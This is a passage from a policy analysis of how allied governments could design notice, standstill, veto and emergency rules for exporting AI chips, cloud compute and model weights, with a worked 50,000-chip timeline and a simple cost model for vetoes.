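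Members should be allowed to object only on grounds that concern the buyer or the goods: military use, diversion, poor security or a broken promise about an earlier delivery. Wolf and Weinstein would bar members from using controls for purely protectionist ends, although they admit that the line between security and trade policy is hard to draw. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade negotiations. A clause could cancel any objection that came with a demand unrelated to the sale, such as a lower tariff. It could also require the objector to refuse similar goods to the same buyer for a year, so that no member could block another's sale and then make the sale itself.

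### When does the waiting start and stop?

The exporting government should give notice on a standard form when one of its companies applies for a licence. For a large chip order, part of the wait can then overlap with production, because the standstill would forbid only delivery. The companies can sign a contract that depends on the licence, and the factory can keep working while the governments talk.

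Silence should count as consent, as it does under the EU's 10-day rule. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice but sets no deadline for the technical body's approval, so an overworked office could stop a sale by doing nothing. That may be tolerable in a treaty meant to slow AI development, but not in a clause among allies who want most sales to go ahead.

Members also need a rule for the period between agreeing on a new control and putting it into law. Just Security reports that Chinese companies rushed to stockpile older Dutch lithography machines after the 2023 understanding, before Dutch licensing caught up. A clause could freeze new deliveries of the affected goods from the date of the agreement, for perhaps six months at most, so that a slow parliament could not extend the freeze indefinitely.

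Cloud access does not need a full standstill, because the provider can cut off access. The customer could start with a tenth of the capacity while the talks continue. The provider's government would then report any large increase, and members could raise the contract again every six months.

For weights, the standstill has to begin before any copy is exported. It need not add much delay if the developer's government gives notice when safety testing begins, since the standstill would overlap with the testing. The recipient could use the model on the developer's servers in the meantime.

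### Who makes the final decision?

A clause could let the exporting state decide after consulting the other members, let a majority of them block the sale, or give each member a veto. Majority voting would make it harder for a single government to obstruct a sale, but a state could still be outvoted on its own exports. Few governments would accept that for ordinary chips.

If members adopt a veto, they will need an override. Without one, a government facing what it considers an unreasonable veto would have to break the agreement to make the sale. The clause might let an exporting country go ahead if two-thirds of the other members agreed, or if its head of government gave written reasons to all of them. CoCom's members rarely used their national interest exception, so an override need not make the veto ineffective.

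Emergencies need a separate procedure. The draft treaty lets parties make urgent transfers for safety or security and report them as soon as practicable. It also lets the head of the technical body change the treaty's technical limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A clause could combine these rules for cloud access. If hackers attacked an ally's power grid, A could give the ally's defenders access to a restricted model immediately, report it within two days and withdraw it after 30 days unless the usual procedure had cleared it. A should not send the weights under this exception, because nobody could enforce the 30-day limit.

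#### Control after delivery

Chips with built-in controls could move part of the decision to a later stage. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof processor on each chip that could enforce rules about how the chip is used. The power to change those rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

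A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguishes fixed rules that bind every user equally from a discretionary power to restrict or shut down particular devices. Fixed rules would suit a clause among suppliers better. If B could switch off D's data centre at any time, B's veto would last as long as the chips did, and D would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere. The paper proposing the draft treaty cites an estimate that a robust version of such technology would take two to five years to develop, so a clause written now would have to work without it.

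### Secrets and updates

Consultation may require B to reveal intelligence and A to reveal a customer. Wolf and Weinstein's standards call for a way to share declassified versions of classified information, which would let B describe a buyer's military links without exposing its source. A's notice could leave out the price, and B's licensing officers would need A's consent before showing the notice to their own industry. A notice for a model that finds software flaws should describe the kind of capability but omit the flaws. Members could publish yearly totals of notices, objections and final outcomes, so outsiders could see how often exporters went ahead.

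Thresholds for chips and models will also become outdated. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a panel of experts meet regularly and lower a limit on computing power when models reach the same ability with less of it. For tools, a June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have US agencies review the key equipment each year for five years, in consultation with allies. A clause could also require yearly reviews but give every member a vote on changes. A two-thirds majority would be safer than unanimity, which would let one member freeze the list, as Russia has done in Wassenaar.

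The table shows how the main choices might differ for the three kinds of transfer.

| Choice | Chips | Cloud access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires notice | Orders above about 750 H100s a year for one buyer and its affiliates | The same capacity rented at one time | Transfer or first publication of a model that passes a capability test |
| When to give notice | With the licence application | Before the contract starts | When safety testing begins |
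| What may happen during talks | Production, but no delivery | Access at a tenth of full scale | Use on the developer's servers only |
| What members can do later | Hold back further batches | Reduce or end access | Almost nothing |
| Emergency rule | Deliver and report at once | Grant access, report in two days, review within 30 | No transfer; offer access instead |

### A calendar for 50,000 chips

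The numbers in this example are illustrative. The regime has ten members. The other members may object within 14 days of a notice, and an objection starts a 30-day standstill.

- **Day 0:** A notifies the other members that its company plans to sell 50,000 chips to the company in D.
- **Day 8:** B objects in writing. It says that the buyer's data centre will serve D's army. The standstill begins.
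- **Days 9 to 37:** A and B hold talks. B shares a declassified summary of its evidence, and A questions the buyer.
- **Day 38:** The standstill ends, and the members apply whichever decision rule they have chosen.

If nobody had objected, A could have issued the licence on day 15. The objection delays the earliest date by 24 days, to day 39. In that time, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter rises by about 6 per cent at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate. The order loses a little of its value, but D would still want the chips.

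The outcome then depends on the decision rule and on B's motives. If B is acting in bad faith, it has no real evidence and wants A to lower a tariff.

| Decision rule | B has good evidence | B acts in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter decides | A can refuse, add conditions or ship anyway from day 39 | A ships from day 39 |
| Five of the other nine members can block | The sale stops if B persuades four others | A ships from day 39 unless B trades favours for four votes |
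| Any member can veto | The sale stops | The sale stops, or A pays for B's consent |

When B has good evidence, its main worry is that A will ignore that evidence. A might deliver 10,000 chips, inspect the data centre and hold back the rest, but it wouldn't have to. If B acts in bad faith, the exporter's power to decide protects A well, because B can gain a few weeks at most.

B could push the earliest licence back to day 45 by objecting on day 14 instead of day 8. Drafters could prevent this by starting the 30 days at the notice instead of the objection. Allowing only one ten-day pause for missing information would set a further, known limit on delay. Without an end date, B could in practice veto a licence just by delaying.

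#### When would a veto be worth its cost?

A veto stops dangerous sales, but it also lets members stop harmless ones. The earlier model can be used to roughly compare the two errors, allowing a dangerous sale and blocking a harmless one. Suppose a sale earns A 10, a dangerous sale also does 8 of harm to each member, and A ignores every objection unless the objector has a veto.

With only two members, a dangerous sale brings 10 of profit and 16 of harm, a net loss of 6. Blocking a harmless sale loses 10 of profit. If a share *s* of all objections concerns dangerous sales, a veto is worthwhile when 6*s* > 10(1 − *s*), which requires *s* to exceed 62.5 per cent. With ten members, the net loss from a dangerous sale rises to 70, and the required share falls to 12.5 per cent. The case for a veto therefore depends heavily on how widely the harm would spread.

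These sums overstate the case for the veto in some ways. If A heeded half of the justified objections without being forced to, the required share among ten members would rise to about 22 per cent. They also leave out D's losses and the chance that an outside seller fills the order. But a model that helps attackers everywhere could harm far more than ten countries.

#### The same calendar for cloud access and weights

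If A's company rented D the 50,000 chips instead, D could use 5,000 of them from day 0. A refusal on day 38 would end the access. D would have no hardware to return and could keep whatever it had computed by then. A bad-faith objection would hurt less than in the chip sale, because D could begin its work.

If the weights were unpublished, A's developer would have to keep every copy until the decision. If it published them on day 5, B's objection on day 8 would have no effect, even under a veto. If it waited, D could use the model on the developer's servers until day 38, so a bad-faith objection would mainly delay D in running the model privately. That delay would matter most to a government that feared losing access, as allied users did in June 2026.
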